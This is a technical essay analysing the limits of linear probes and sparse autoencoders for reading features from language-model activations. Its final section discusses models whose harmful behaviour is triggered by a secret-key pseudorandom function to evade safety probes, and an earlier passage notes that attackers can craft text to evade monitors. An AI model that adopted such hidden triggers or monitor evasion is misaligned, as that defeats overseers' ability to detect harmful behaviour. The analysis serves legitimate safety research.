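For small k, Chen and colleagues found a way to keep elimination useful despite noise. Their algorithm picks a random subset of coordinates and solves for those alone, which can succeed only if the subset contains all the relevant ones. With k = 4 and 10% noise, the subset has 40 coordinates, so each attempt needs only 40 labels, and all 40 are correct 1.5% of the time. The subset contains the four relevant coordinates about once in 128 million draws. The algorithm therefore needs roughly ten billion small eliminations, compared with 10¹³ sets for exhaustive search.

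### Learning parity with noise

When the parity may involve any number of coordinates and a constant fraction of labels are wrong, the problem is called learning parity with noise. Cryptographers have used its assumed hardness to build pseudorandom generators, secret-key encryption and message authentication. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) reports that the fastest known algorithm is still the one Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It needs 2^(O(d/log d)) time and samples for d coordinates, which is only slightly better than trying all 2^d parities.

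The algorithm looks for small groups of equations whose sum cancels every unknown except one. The groups must be small because adding t equations reduces the correlation from ρ to ρ^t. To find them, the algorithm divides the coordinates into blocks and sorts the equations into buckets, each containing equations with the same values in the last block. Within each bucket, it adds one equation to all the others, which sets that block to zero, then repeats the process for the next block.

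In the version that Kothari and colleagues describe, d = 4,096 gives six blocks of about 683 coordinates. Each final equation is a sum of up to 64 original ones, so its correlation is about 0.8⁶⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is small but usable. The sorting is infeasible, however, because it needs more equations than the number of values a block can take, which is about 2⁶⁸³, or more than 10²⁰⁵. Changing the number of blocks lowers this figure, but not enough to make the sorting feasible. A later algorithm by Lyubashevsky needs only d^(1+γ) equations, for any small constant γ, but takes time 2^(O(d/log log d)).

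Even so, lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms can overstate a problem's difficulty. Kothari and colleagues adapted the bucket method to refutation, the task of proving that no parity matches much more than half of a set of random labels. They also showed that sum-of-squares programs need degree proportional to d for this task when the equations are somewhat sparser than usual. Researchers usually interpret such a degree as a running time exponential in d, but the bucket method is faster. This is consistent with the prediction that the problem is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, because the bucket method takes far longer than polynomial time.

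### Random 3-XOR-SAT and the noise condition

Random 3-XOR-SAT is the best-known case where Gaussian elimination conflicts with the low-degree prediction. It has n unknown bits and m equations, each of which gives the sum, modulo 2, of three randomly chosen bits. Under P, a hidden assignment satisfies all the equations, while under Q the right-hand sides are coin flips. The equations are sparse and the hidden object is dense, which is the reverse of the probe problem.

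Gaussian elimination distinguishes the two cases once the number of equations, m, is slightly larger than n. Kunisky et al. and Wein both report that low-degree polynomials fail until m is about n^1.5. For n = 4,096, elimination needs about 4,100 equations and low-degree polynomials need about 262,000.

The gap comes from the number of equations that each method combines. Detecting the hidden assignment means finding a group of equations in which every unknown appears an even number of times. The left-hand sides then cancel, so the right-hand sides must add up to zero under P, while under Q their sum is equally likely to be zero or one. At about n^1.5 equations, two of them are likely to contain the same three unknowns, which gives a group of size two. With fewer equations, the smallest group is larger. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) gives a formula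 that puts the smallest group at roughly 150 for 21,600 equations in 4,096 unknowns, ignoring logarithmic factors. A low-degree polynomial cannot combine that many equations, but elimination can combine thousands.

If a constant fraction of the right-hand sides are wrong, large groups become useless. At ρ = 0.8, the sum over a group of 150 has a correlation of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. For this noisy problem, the low-degree prediction closely matches the known algorithms. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (Mao, 2026) proves that polynomials of degree D need on the order of n^1.5/(√D·ρ²) equations, so quadrupling the degree halves the number of equations. It also gives an algorithm that succeeds with about that many equations in time n^(D+O(1)), for slowly growing D.

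Hopkins's conjecture requires noise for this reason. Without that condition, 3-XOR-SAT would be a counterexample. The conjecture also adds noise to every entry of the data, not only to the labels. If each coordinate of an activation has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh coin flip, the correlation for a parity of k coordinates is multiplied by 0.99^k. This leaves 96% of the correlation for four coordinates and about a billionth for 2,048.

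The noise must also stay constant as n grows. Bangachev describes an algorithm that tolerates noise of slightly less than n^(−0.8), or about one wrong equation in 780 for n = 4,096, and needs slightly more than n^1.2 equations, or about 21,600. It works as follows:

1. Set aside n^0.8 of the unknowns, and keep the equations that contain exactly two of the others.
2. Treat each of these equations as an edge between its two outside unknowns. This gives an ordinary graph, in which short cycles are easy to find.
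3. Add up the equations around each cycle, which cancels the outside unknowns.
4. Apply elimination to the results, which now involve only the n^0.8 unknowns set aside.

The final sum contains on the order of n^0.8 equations, few enough that often none of them is wrong. Low-degree bounds predict hardness at every noise level, so they are wrong when the noise is this small. Bangachev leaves open the problem of designing a heuristic that accounts for the amount of noise. The prediction can also fail at constant noise, since *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) uses codes to build noisy k-XOR instances that a polynomial-time algorithm solves.

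How noisy a probe's labels are depends on where they come from. If human annotators get one label in a hundred wrong, repeated elimination is already infeasible at d = 4,096. A program that computes a property of the text can label it without errors. If the coordinates can also be read exactly as bits, a low-degree bound gives no reason to think that a parity of them is hard to find.

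## A feature carried by a few neurons

No single coordinate reveals anything about a balanced parity. Many features should be easier, because each relevant neuron carries part of the signal by itself. Suppose that a yes-or-no feature shifts the average value of s neurons in a layer and leaves the other d − s alone. The standard model writes an activation as

x = yμ + noise,

where y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise is an independent standard normal number in each coordinate, and μ has s nonzero coordinates, each equal to √(λ/s) or −√(λ/s). The signal strength λ is the squared length of μ. The best probe is linear: it outputs yes when μ·x is positive, and with λ = 1 it is right 84% of the time.

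The running example has d = 4,096, s = 50 and λ = 1. A relevant neuron then averages 0.14 in one class and −0.14 in the other, and the noise has standard deviation 1.

### Finding the neurons with labels

The researcher averages yx over N labelled activations, as for the sign feature, then keeps the s largest coordinates of the average, sets the others to zero and uses the result as the probe's weights. The average equals μ plus an error of about 1/√N in each coordinate, and the largest of the d errors is about √(2(log d)/N). The relevant coordinates of μ are as large as that error when N is about 2s(log d)/λ, or 830.

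With 830 labelled activations, this method picks about 42 of the 50 relevant neurons, and the probe is right about 80% of the time. A probe that uses all 4,096 coordinates of the average is right only 66% of the time. Finding all 50 neurons takes about 2,400 labelled activations.

Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, proved that no method, however slow, can reliably find the exact set of neurons from much fewer than 2s·log(d − s)/λ labelled activations. They also showed that keeping the s largest coordinates is the maximum-likelihood choice, so an exhaustive search would do no better, and the problem with labels has no statistical-computational gap.

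### Finding them without labels

Without labels, the average activation is zero because the two classes cancel. The relevant neurons still differ in variance, which is 1 + λ/s for them (1.02 in the example) and 1 for the others. This difference of 0.02 is the square of the 0.14 shift in the mean that can be measured with labels. The number of samples needed to detect a change grows with the inverse square of its size, so it scales with s² instead of s when there are no labels.

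The simplest method keeps the neurons with the largest variance. It needs about 4s²(log d)/λ² activations, or 83,000, to distinguish a change of 0.02 from the sampling errors of 4,096 variances. Principal component analysis does much better here, even though it ignores the sparsity. It starts to find μ at d/λ², or 4,096 activations. Another method sets the small entries of the covariance matrix to zero before computing the leading eigenvector. Azar and Nadler report that it needs on the order of s²/λ² activations, which is 2,500.

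The information limit is lower. For λ up to 1, Azar and Nadler's bound for exact recovery without labels is about 2s·log(d − s)/λ² samples, which is again 830 at λ = 1. A search over all sets of 50 neurons can succeed with a sample size of that order, but there are about 10¹¹⁶ such sets. The table ignores constant factors and adds a weaker signal, λ = 1/4, at which the best probe is right 69% of the time.

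| Method | λ = 1 | λ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 830 | 3,300 |
| Without labels, unlimited computation | 830 | 13,000 |
| Without labels, covariance thresholding | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Without labels, principal component analysis | 4,096 | 66,000 |

The gap between the second and third rows is the predicted computational hardness. In practice it is small, because s² is less than d whenever s is below √d, and principal component analysis always works with d/λ² activations. For weak signals, labels reduce the number of activations needed by more than unlimited computation would, because that number grows as 1/λ with labels and as 1/λ² without them.

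### Lower bounds for sparse clustering

Statisticians call the unlabelled problem sparse clustering. To see where s² enters the low-degree calculation, let m be the cosine of the angle between two independent draws of μ. The squared norm of the full likelihood ratio is

E[e^(Nλm)] with labels and E[cosh(λm)^N] without them.

With labels, the first term that does not average to zero is ½N²λ²m². Since m² averages 1/d, detection alone takes only about √d/λ activations, or 64. Without labels, the first such term is ½Nλ²m², because the expansion of cosh has no odd powers. This gives the same threshold as principal component analysis, d/λ².

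Sparse directions produce a second threshold. Two random sets of s neurons share s²/d neurons on average, so when s is well below √d, most pairs share none and have m = 0. A pair that shares one neuron has m = ±1/s, far above the typical size of 1/√d. Higher-degree polynomials involve higher powers of Nλ²/s², so these rare pairs dominate once N passes s²/λ² by a logarithmic factor.

Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, proved that low-degree tests fail when N is both a constant factor below d/λ² and much smaller than s²/(λ² log(dN)). They also showed by reduction that if detection is hard in this range, no polynomial-time algorithm can sort the activations into the two classes better than guessing. Other researchers found a similar barrier using a reduction from a variant of planted clique and using statistical queries, so the prediction does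 not depend only on the low-degree conjecture.

These results describe what happens as the dimensions grow, and the running example is too small for them to be useful. In that example, the second condition requires N to be much smaller than about 170, which is already below the information limit of 830. Ignoring constants, the theorem adds to the information limit only when a layer has at least several hundred thousand neurons.

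Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational Lower Bounds in Latent Models*, extended the bound from two groups to any number K. They also worked on clustering directly, by asking how well a polynomial of the data can predict whether two given activations belong to the same group. Below their barrier, polynomials of degree slightly above log N do hardly better than a constant guess. (The theorem is no more use at this size than the earlier one. It contains a factor D¹⁴, which at degree 2 is already 16,384, compared with an s² of 2,500.)

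In their account of the barrier, an efficient algorithm has to find the relevant neurons before it knows the groups, which requires the squared separation between groups to be of order s/√N. An exhaustive search can try out a grouping first and then check which neurons differ between the groups, so for this step the squared separation only has to be of order s√K/N. With s = 50, K = 2 and N = 830, the two figures are 1.7 and 0.09. Labels supply the grouping at the start, so an efficient algorithm can then find the neurons as easily as an exhaustive search can.

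### A few labels among many unlabelled activations

Labels are often scarce, while unlabelled activations are very easy to collect. Azar and Nadler studied a method that uses the labelled activations to discard most of the neurons, then runs principal component analysis on the unlabelled activations of the remaining neurons.

A set of 250 labelled activations is too small to identify the 50 relevant neurons alone, but we can use it to narrow the search. If we keep the tenth of the neurons whose averages differ most between the classes, the 410 we keep include about 36 of the relevant ones. Principal component analysis on those 410 starts to find the direction at about 800 unlabelled activations, instead of 4,096 without the screening. The labels also determine which end of the direction means yes.

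The general theorem sets s = d^α, with α below ½, and allows s^γ/λ² unlabelled activations, with γ between 1 and 2. Labelled activations alone are enough to find nearly all the neurons when there are more than (1 − α) · 2s(log d)/λ of them. Adding the unlabelled activations lowers this threshold to (1 − γα) · 2s(log d)/λ. In the running example α is 0.47, so for γ = 1.5 the number of labels needed falls from about 440 to 245. Between these two thresholds, the labelled set alone is too small for any method, and the low-degree conjecture implies that the unlabelled set alone is too small for any efficient one.

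A very small number of labels does not help. Azar and Nadler proved that the low-degree advantage for the pooled data stays bounded if γ is below 2 and the labelled fraction is below ½ − α, which is about 25 labels here. They conjecture that the problem is still hard between that point and the range where their method works.

They also ran simulations with d = 100,000, s = 100 and λ = 3, where the best possible error rate is 4.2%. Their methods that used both labelled and unlabelled data came close to that rate with 200 labelled activations and enough unlabelled ones. Methods that used only one kind had much higher errors.

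The labels don't have to name the feature. *Can Metadata Fix the Gauge?* (Xiang and Zhou, 2026) considers samples from many sources, each of which may reverse the sign of the signal, as a sensor mounted backwards would. Knowing which source each sample came from leaves the problem equivalent to sparse principal component analysis, but noisy records of whether two sources have the same or opposite orientation turn it into the easy problem of finding a sparse mean. If each text is its own source, such a record is an annotator's judgement that two texts agree or disagree on some property. For 1,000 texts, and ignoring constants, about 7,000 of the half million possible comparisons should be enough.

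So in this model, the predicted hardness applies to finding the feature without labels and doesn't affect supervised probes. The same is true of much of the hardness that low-degree theory predicts for clustering and component analysis. But the band feature and large noisy parities stay hard even when every activation has a label.

### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The coefficients are called latents. If each latent stood for one concept, a feature spread over thousands of neurons would be carried by a few latents, and a probe could use those instead of the neurons. At unit signal strength, finding 16 relevant latents among 16,000 would take about 310 labels by the formula above, whereas a probe on all the coordinates would need thousands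 to approach its best accuracy.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page. They used last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the classes (the screening step described above) and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression with and without principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

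To avoid picking winners after the fact, they imagined a practitioner who chooses whichever method has the best AUC on validation data. They then compared test results with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulty, this practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

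| Condition | What they varied | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples labelled yes | no meaningful gain |
| Label noise | up to half of the labels flipped | no gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | 8 datasets with translated or altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

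Individually, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave these probes each latent's largest value across all tokens, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use several tokens, through a probe that learns how much weight to give each one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey of the field, concludes that earlier positive results need not contradict these, because the studies differ in their pooling, classifiers and baselines.

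The sparse-mean model explains part of this. With enough labels, a linear probe finds the direction on its own, so a dictionary learned from unlabelled data adds nothing. But the model does not explain the failure with scarce data, where a correct sparse basis should help most. Imbalance and random label noise don't explain it either, since in the model both act like having fewer labels. A 5% share of yes examples multiplies the number of labels needed by about five, and flipping a quarter of the labels multiplies it by four.

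The latents are more likely to be at fault. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. Linear probes trained on two million of these activations reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar weakness under shifted inputs. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the texts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes also fail under a shift, to new combinations of familiar concepts, when a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

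Alternatively, real activations may have a small effective dimension, so that an ordinary linear probe already needs few labels. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) finds that its improved autoencoder designs beat older ones only marginally on the same 113 datasets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when probes could use five latents, which suggests that much of the performance comes from using labels to select the latents. Small differences between designs are also hard to measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) judged a probing benchmark of this kind the most reliable of the metrics tested, but it distinguished variants of one architecture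 poorly.

Latents did help in one case where the labels had systematic errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and the majority label differed from the dataset's for about a quarter of them. On those sentences, a single latent matched the majority label more often than a 128-latent probe did, and logistic regression on the raw activations did considerably worse than both. Averaging removes random label errors, but a probe learns systematic ones along with the feature.

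## Many features stored in fewer dimensions

Sparse autoencoders usually learn far more directions than the layer has dimensions, because researchers expect a layer to hold more features than it has room for at right angles. They call this arrangement superposition. The standard model writes an activation as

x = Az,

where z lists the values of M features and at most s of them are nonzero (active) in any one text. A is a matrix with d rows and M columns, and its column a_i is the direction of feature i. The activation is thus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. When M exceeds d, linear probes cannot respond only to their own features. The unwanted response is called interference, and it limits probes even when the activations contain no noise.

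### Linear storage and linear reading

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the network stores features z as activations x = Az. Linear readability, which they call linear accessibility, means that each feature z_i has a probe vector b_i such that b_i·x is within a small error ε of z_i.

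*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single dimension stores two yes-or-no features as x = z₁ − z₂. Each feature is active in a fraction p of texts, independently of the other. A decoder that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise recovers z₁ unless both features are active. At p = 5%, it explains about 95% of the variance of z₁, whereas no linear function of x explains more than half, however rare the features are. The quadratic (x² + x)/2 gives the same output as this decoder, because it equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0 and x = −1.

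A linear probe that only classifies a feature as active or inactive does much better than this cap suggests. With a threshold at ½, it is wrong only when both features are active, which happens in 0.25% of texts. No decoder can distinguish these texts from those with neither feature active, because x is 0 in both cases.

### How non-linear decoding works

Recovering z requires that no two lists with at most s active features produce the same activation. Two such lists differ in at most 2s places, so if the values can be any numbers, A must map every list with between 1 and 2s nonzero entries to a nonzero activation.

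Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that d of order s·log(M/s) is enough. A suitable random matrix of that size meets a somewhat stronger version of the condition, and an efficient algorithm called basis pursuit then recovers every such z exactly. Among all lists z′ with Az′ = x, basis pursuit picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

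Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The directions add up to zero, so if only the first feature is active, with value 1, the lists that fit the activation are (1 + c, c, c) for any number c. The sum |1 + c| + 2|c| is smallest at c = 0, the correct answer. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the candidates are (1 + c, 1 + c, c). The smallest sum is then at c = −1, so basis pursuit returns (0, 0, −1) instead of (1, 1, 0). Two dimensions are enough for these three features only if one is active at a time.

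### How many dimensions linear probes need

Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions d are needed for linear probes to read all M features to within ε, whichever s features are active and whatever values between −1 and 1 they take. They proved that, for a fixed ε, on the order of s²·log M dimensions are enough and at least on the order of (s²/log s)·log(M/s) are necessary.

The upper bound uses random directions of length 1, and each feature's direction is also its probe. If d is a large enough multiple of s²(log M)/ε², every pair of directions has an overlap (inner product) below ε/s, so the s active features together shift any score by less than ε.

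The proof of the lower bound uses the M × M matrix of responses b_i·a_j of every probe to every feature. This matrix has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. The next step is to assume that d is below the bound.

1. Call two features an interfering pair if the probe for one responds to the other by more than ε/s. A 2003 theorem by Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. Since the rank here is at most d, every group of M/(4s + 1) features must contain an interfering pair.
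2. Draw a graph whose points are the features and whose edges join interfering pairs. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of edges such a graph can have. That number is large enough that some probe responds too strongly to at least 2s other features.
3. At least s of those responses have the same sign. When exactly those s features are active, they shift the probe's score by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent.

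The proof uses the responses b_i·a_j because the overlaps between feature directions don't determine whether linear probes can read the features. Garg and colleagues constructed cases in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and linear probes still read every feature. A probe only has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' directions. In these cases it is also nearly at right angles to its own feature's direction, so a successful probe's weights need not show how the network stores the feature. But if all the vectors have length close to 1, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

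Adding a threshold does not change the lower bound's rate of growth. If each probe is scaled so that its feature gives a score of 1 when active alone, the threshold must be below 1. If s other features each add more than 1/s, the score exceeds 1 and the probe raises a false alarm. Thresholding allows a larger error than estimating z_i accurately, but this changes only the constant in the bound. An increasing activation function such as a rectified linear unit does not help either, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

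*Stop Probing, Start Coding* applies these formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Ignoring constants, non-linear decoding needs about 900 dimensions and linear probes need about 20,000. A layer of width 4,096 falls between the two.

These figures are only a rough guide. The lower bound for estimating values applies only when ε is above √5·s^1.5/√M, which is 2.2 in this example, larger than any feature's value. With 25 million features, an error of 0.45 would meet this condition, and the two figures would be about 1,200 and 27,000. The constant in the upper bound is also large. For a million features, 100 active and an error of ½, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, which is more than one per feature. At width 4,096, it guarantees correct answers only for up to four active features.

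The lower bound also applies to all M features together, so it does not show that any particular feature is unreadable. A network can store an important feature in its own dimension and have the others share the remaining dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model whose best solution gives the most important features their own dimensions, makes a middle group share dimensions and drops the least important ones.

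### Typical combinations of features

The quadratic requirement comes from the worst combination of active features. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two of them has a standard deviation of 1/64. The 100 features that overlap most with a given feature would add about 6 to its score, compared with a signal of 1. But the interference from 100 features picked at random has a standard deviation of only about 0.16.

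Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proved that order s·log M dimensions are enough in this typical case. The theorem assumes that the directions are random and that the choice of active features and their values does not depend on them. Without noise, all M scores are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2s/ε²)·ln(2M/δ).

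For a million features, with ε = ½ and δ = 1%, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active features, and about 15,300 are enough for 100. There is no matching lower bound, so fewer dimensions may also work. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

A researcher who trains a probe for one feature does not need probes for the other 999,999 to be accurate. At width 4,096 with 100 active features of value 1, a threshold of ½ is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the probe raises a false alarm in about 0.07% of texts. Its AUC is above 0.9999. But the average feature is active in only one text in 10,000, so the probe gives about seven false alarms for every correct detection. Superposition can thus make a probe for a rare feature unreliable in use while barely affecting its AUC.

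The worst case still matters for a safety monitor, because someone may choose the text to evade it. Shi and colleagues report a related effect in toy models, where an attacker makes small changes to the input that activate many overlapping directions at once. Vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Features that occur together

In real text, some features tend to be active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of these correlations with a small autoencoder that compresses lists of the words present in passages of Wikipedia. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words, so the researchers know both the features and their directions.

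One study found that interference between features can help, because words that occur together tend to have similar directions. For example, "December" adds to the score for "Christmas" in passages that contain both. The directions for the twelve months form a circle, and no two are at right angles, but a linear decoder explains 98% of the variance of the month features.

This is possible because of the features' covariance. If the covariance matrix has rank at most d, the features vary in at most d independent ways, and a linear map can recover all of them exactly, even when many are active. For real text, the covariance matrix is only approximately low-rank. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear decoder to reach that level.

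A linear readout that uses correlations partly measures the context. The autoencoder reconstructs "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in ordinary passages but hardly at all when one of these words appears alone. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. A linear probe can rely on context in the same way, and we could not detect this from its accuracy on ordinary text.

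The problem arises when familiar features appear in new combinations, as in Vompa's example of "Christmas in July". *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this on artificial data by withholding some combinations during training. With up to 500 features, linear probes were right on 83% of the new combinations. Sparse decoding, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, was right on 92% with learned directions and about 97% with the true ones.

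*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes measuring the interference between two features as the product of three quantities: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their values when both are active. By this measure, features that never occur together do not interfere, no matter how much their directions overlap. The measure suits reconstruction better than probing, because a probe can still respond to an overlapping feature when the feature it is meant to detect is absent.

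### Known and unknown directions

An accurate linear probe may not exist for features stored in superposition, because linear probes can express only linear functions. The obstacle is therefore existence rather than learning or detection. Anyone who knows A can still recover the features in polynomial time with basis pursuit, which is a non-linear decoder. Low-degree lower bounds limit the search for hidden structure, so they do not apply when A is given.

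In a trained network, however, A is unknown. A feature's direction can be found from labels for that feature if it is independent of the others, but sparse decoding also requires the directions of the other active features. Researchers usually try to learn these directions from unlabelled activations, an approach called dictionary learning.

Barez and colleagues explain that when directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of them can produce the same activation, so the activations may not determine which combination is the right one. They add that such overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can give different directions. Barez and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder while pushing the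 directions towards right angles with each other, but this changes the network under study.

Learning can also fail when recovery looks possible in principle. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained autoencoders on artificial activations that stored 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight or fewer active on average. The compressed-sensing formula, ignoring constants, requires only about 28 dimensions. None of 200 training runs recovered all the directions, nor did any of 3,300 further runs with a more common training method. Yet the autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the directions are correct.

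*Stop Probing, Start Coding* traced the failure to the learned directions. Sparse decoding with the true A stayed nearly perfect up to 10,000 features, but with learned directions the correlation between recovered and true values fell to about 0.3 at that size. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with sparse decoding on the same directions did not help much. More data helped classical dictionary learning on a small problem with 100 features in 47 dimensions, raising the correlation from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples.

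The differences were small on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Sparse decoding with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy across eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for autoencoder probes. Superposition seems to lower the accuracy of linear probes only slightly on these tasks, but the datasets do not test new combinations of features.

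Computational hardness can return when the directions are unknown. Some dictionary-learning algorithms look for a sparse vector in the subspace spanned by the d columns of the activation table. This vector lists one feature's values across N texts. *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) proves that low-degree polynomials cannot detect such a vector in an otherwise random subspace when N is much smaller than (ρd)², where ρ is the fraction of texts in which the feature is active. For d = 4,096 and a feature active in 10% of texts, (ρd)² is about 170,000, and researchers can easily collect that many texts. The result does not directly cover superposition, because the vector is generally outside that subspace when features outnumber dimensions.

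## A feature computed with a secret key inside the network

In most of the cases so far, a feature was hard to read because of how it was spread over the data or over the dimensions of a layer. A feature can also be hard to read because the network computes it by a rule that nobody can infer from examples, which cryptographers call a pseudorandom function. Haralambiev (2026) uses such a function in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* to argue that no efficient probe can detect certain harmful behaviours.

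### Functions that look random without the key

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, give two requirements. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell F_k from a function whose values are independent coin flips, even if the algorithm can query the function on inputs of its choice.

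The AES cipher scrambles blocks of 16 characters with a key of at least 128 bits. Suppose a feature is the first bit that AES outputs when it encrypts the first 16 characters of a text with a 128-bit key. Someone with the key can label any text immediately, but AES is designed so that the labels look random to everyone else.

About 140 labelled texts contain enough information to identify the key. A wrong key should agree with all 140 labels with probability 2^(−140), and there are about 2^128 wrong keys, so the chance that any of them fits is about one in 4,000. But finding the right key by exhaustive search means trying up to 3 × 10³⁸ keys. Every pseudorandom function has a statistical-computational gap of this kind, because a number of samples proportional to the key's length is enough in principle to identify the key.

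The labels are hard to predict even without noise. Gaussian elimination can recover a large parity when every label is correct, but by definition no efficient algorithm can recover a pseudorandom function from correct labels. The argument also does not need Hopkins's conjecture. If a polynomial of constant degree in the dataset strongly separated the labels from coin flips, thresholding it would be an efficient test, and the definition rules out such a test.

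The same reasoning rules out efficient learning of F_k. If an efficient learner could predict F_k on fresh inputs slightly better than chance, it could be used to distinguish F_k from coin flips, just as a trained probe that beat chance would have revealed the thin parallel layers.

Bogdanov and Rosen report that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of either is an assumption, since it would imply P ≠ NP. Very simple functions, such as linear threshold functions of the input, cannot be pseudorandom because efficient algorithms can learn them. But threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute pseudorandom functions if the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard, so a network of fixed depth can too.

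### The theorem about inputs and the corollary about activations

Haralambiev first argues that deception probes detect a conflict between a model's harmful output and its internal representation of what is right, so they should miss a model in which the two agree. In the paper's experiment, such probes caught a model that gave hostile answers on one topic but mostly missed a second model that justified the same hostility as protective. This result does not test the cryptographic claim, because an ordinary classifier can recognise a topic from the text.

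That claim concerns a model whose harmful behaviour depends on a pseudorandom function F_k with secret key k. The model behaves badly on an input x when a particular bit computed from F_k(x) is 1, which happens for half of all inputs, and behaves well otherwise. Haralambiev proves that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can predict noticeably better than chance whether a new input will trigger the bad behaviour, even after observing the model's behaviour on many other inputs.

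The proof turns a successful predictor into a test for pseudorandomness:

1. Take an unknown function G, which is either F_k or a table of coin flips, and imitate the model by using G in place of F_k.
2. Run the predictor on this imitation, and let it produce a rule for recognising triggers.
3. Check the rule on fresh inputs. It beats chance if G is F_k, but not if G is random.

This argument is sound, but it applies to prediction from the input alone. Anyone who runs the model on the fresh input sees whether it behaves badly. A probe falls between these two cases because it uses activations from a partial run of the model.

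Haralambiev's corollary extends the theorem to linear probes. It assumes that the activation z(x) can be computed from x in polynomial time and that the probe's weights come from polynomially many samples. In the proof, the network and probe together form a polynomial-time predictor, so the probe cannot beat chance.

The corollary does not follow, because the theorem covers only predictors that lack the key, and the network that computes z(x) contains it. The test for pseudorandomness has access only to the function G, so it can reproduce the model's outputs but not its internal activations. If G is a table of coin flips, no small network exists whose activations the test could compute.

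In a simple counterexample that meets both of the corollary's conditions, one of the 4,096 coordinates of a late layer is 1 when the trigger is present and −1 when it is absent. A linear probe that reads this coordinate is always right. The probe is also easy to learn, because if the other coordinates are random signs, the chance that any of them matches the labels on all 20 labelled activations is about 0.4%.

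Haralambiev acknowledges part of the problem in the paper's appendix. A note there treats the network's computation of F_k as a black box, which amounts to assuming that the weights conceal how it works. Haralambiev writes that a proof covering someone who can see inside the network would need indistinguishability obfuscation, and leaves this step as a conjecture. Obfuscation of this kind rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour. But it leaves a program's outputs unchanged, so it cannot hide the trigger at the last layer if the harmful output is recognisable.

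### Where in the network the argument holds

The argument is correct for the layers before the key enters the computation. Their activations depend only on the text and on weights unrelated to the key, so the test for pseudorandomness can compute them without the key. No efficient procedure can train a probe of any kind on these layers to predict the trigger. The same is true of every layer if the network does not contain the key, as when the label depends on a cipher that only the annotator can compute.

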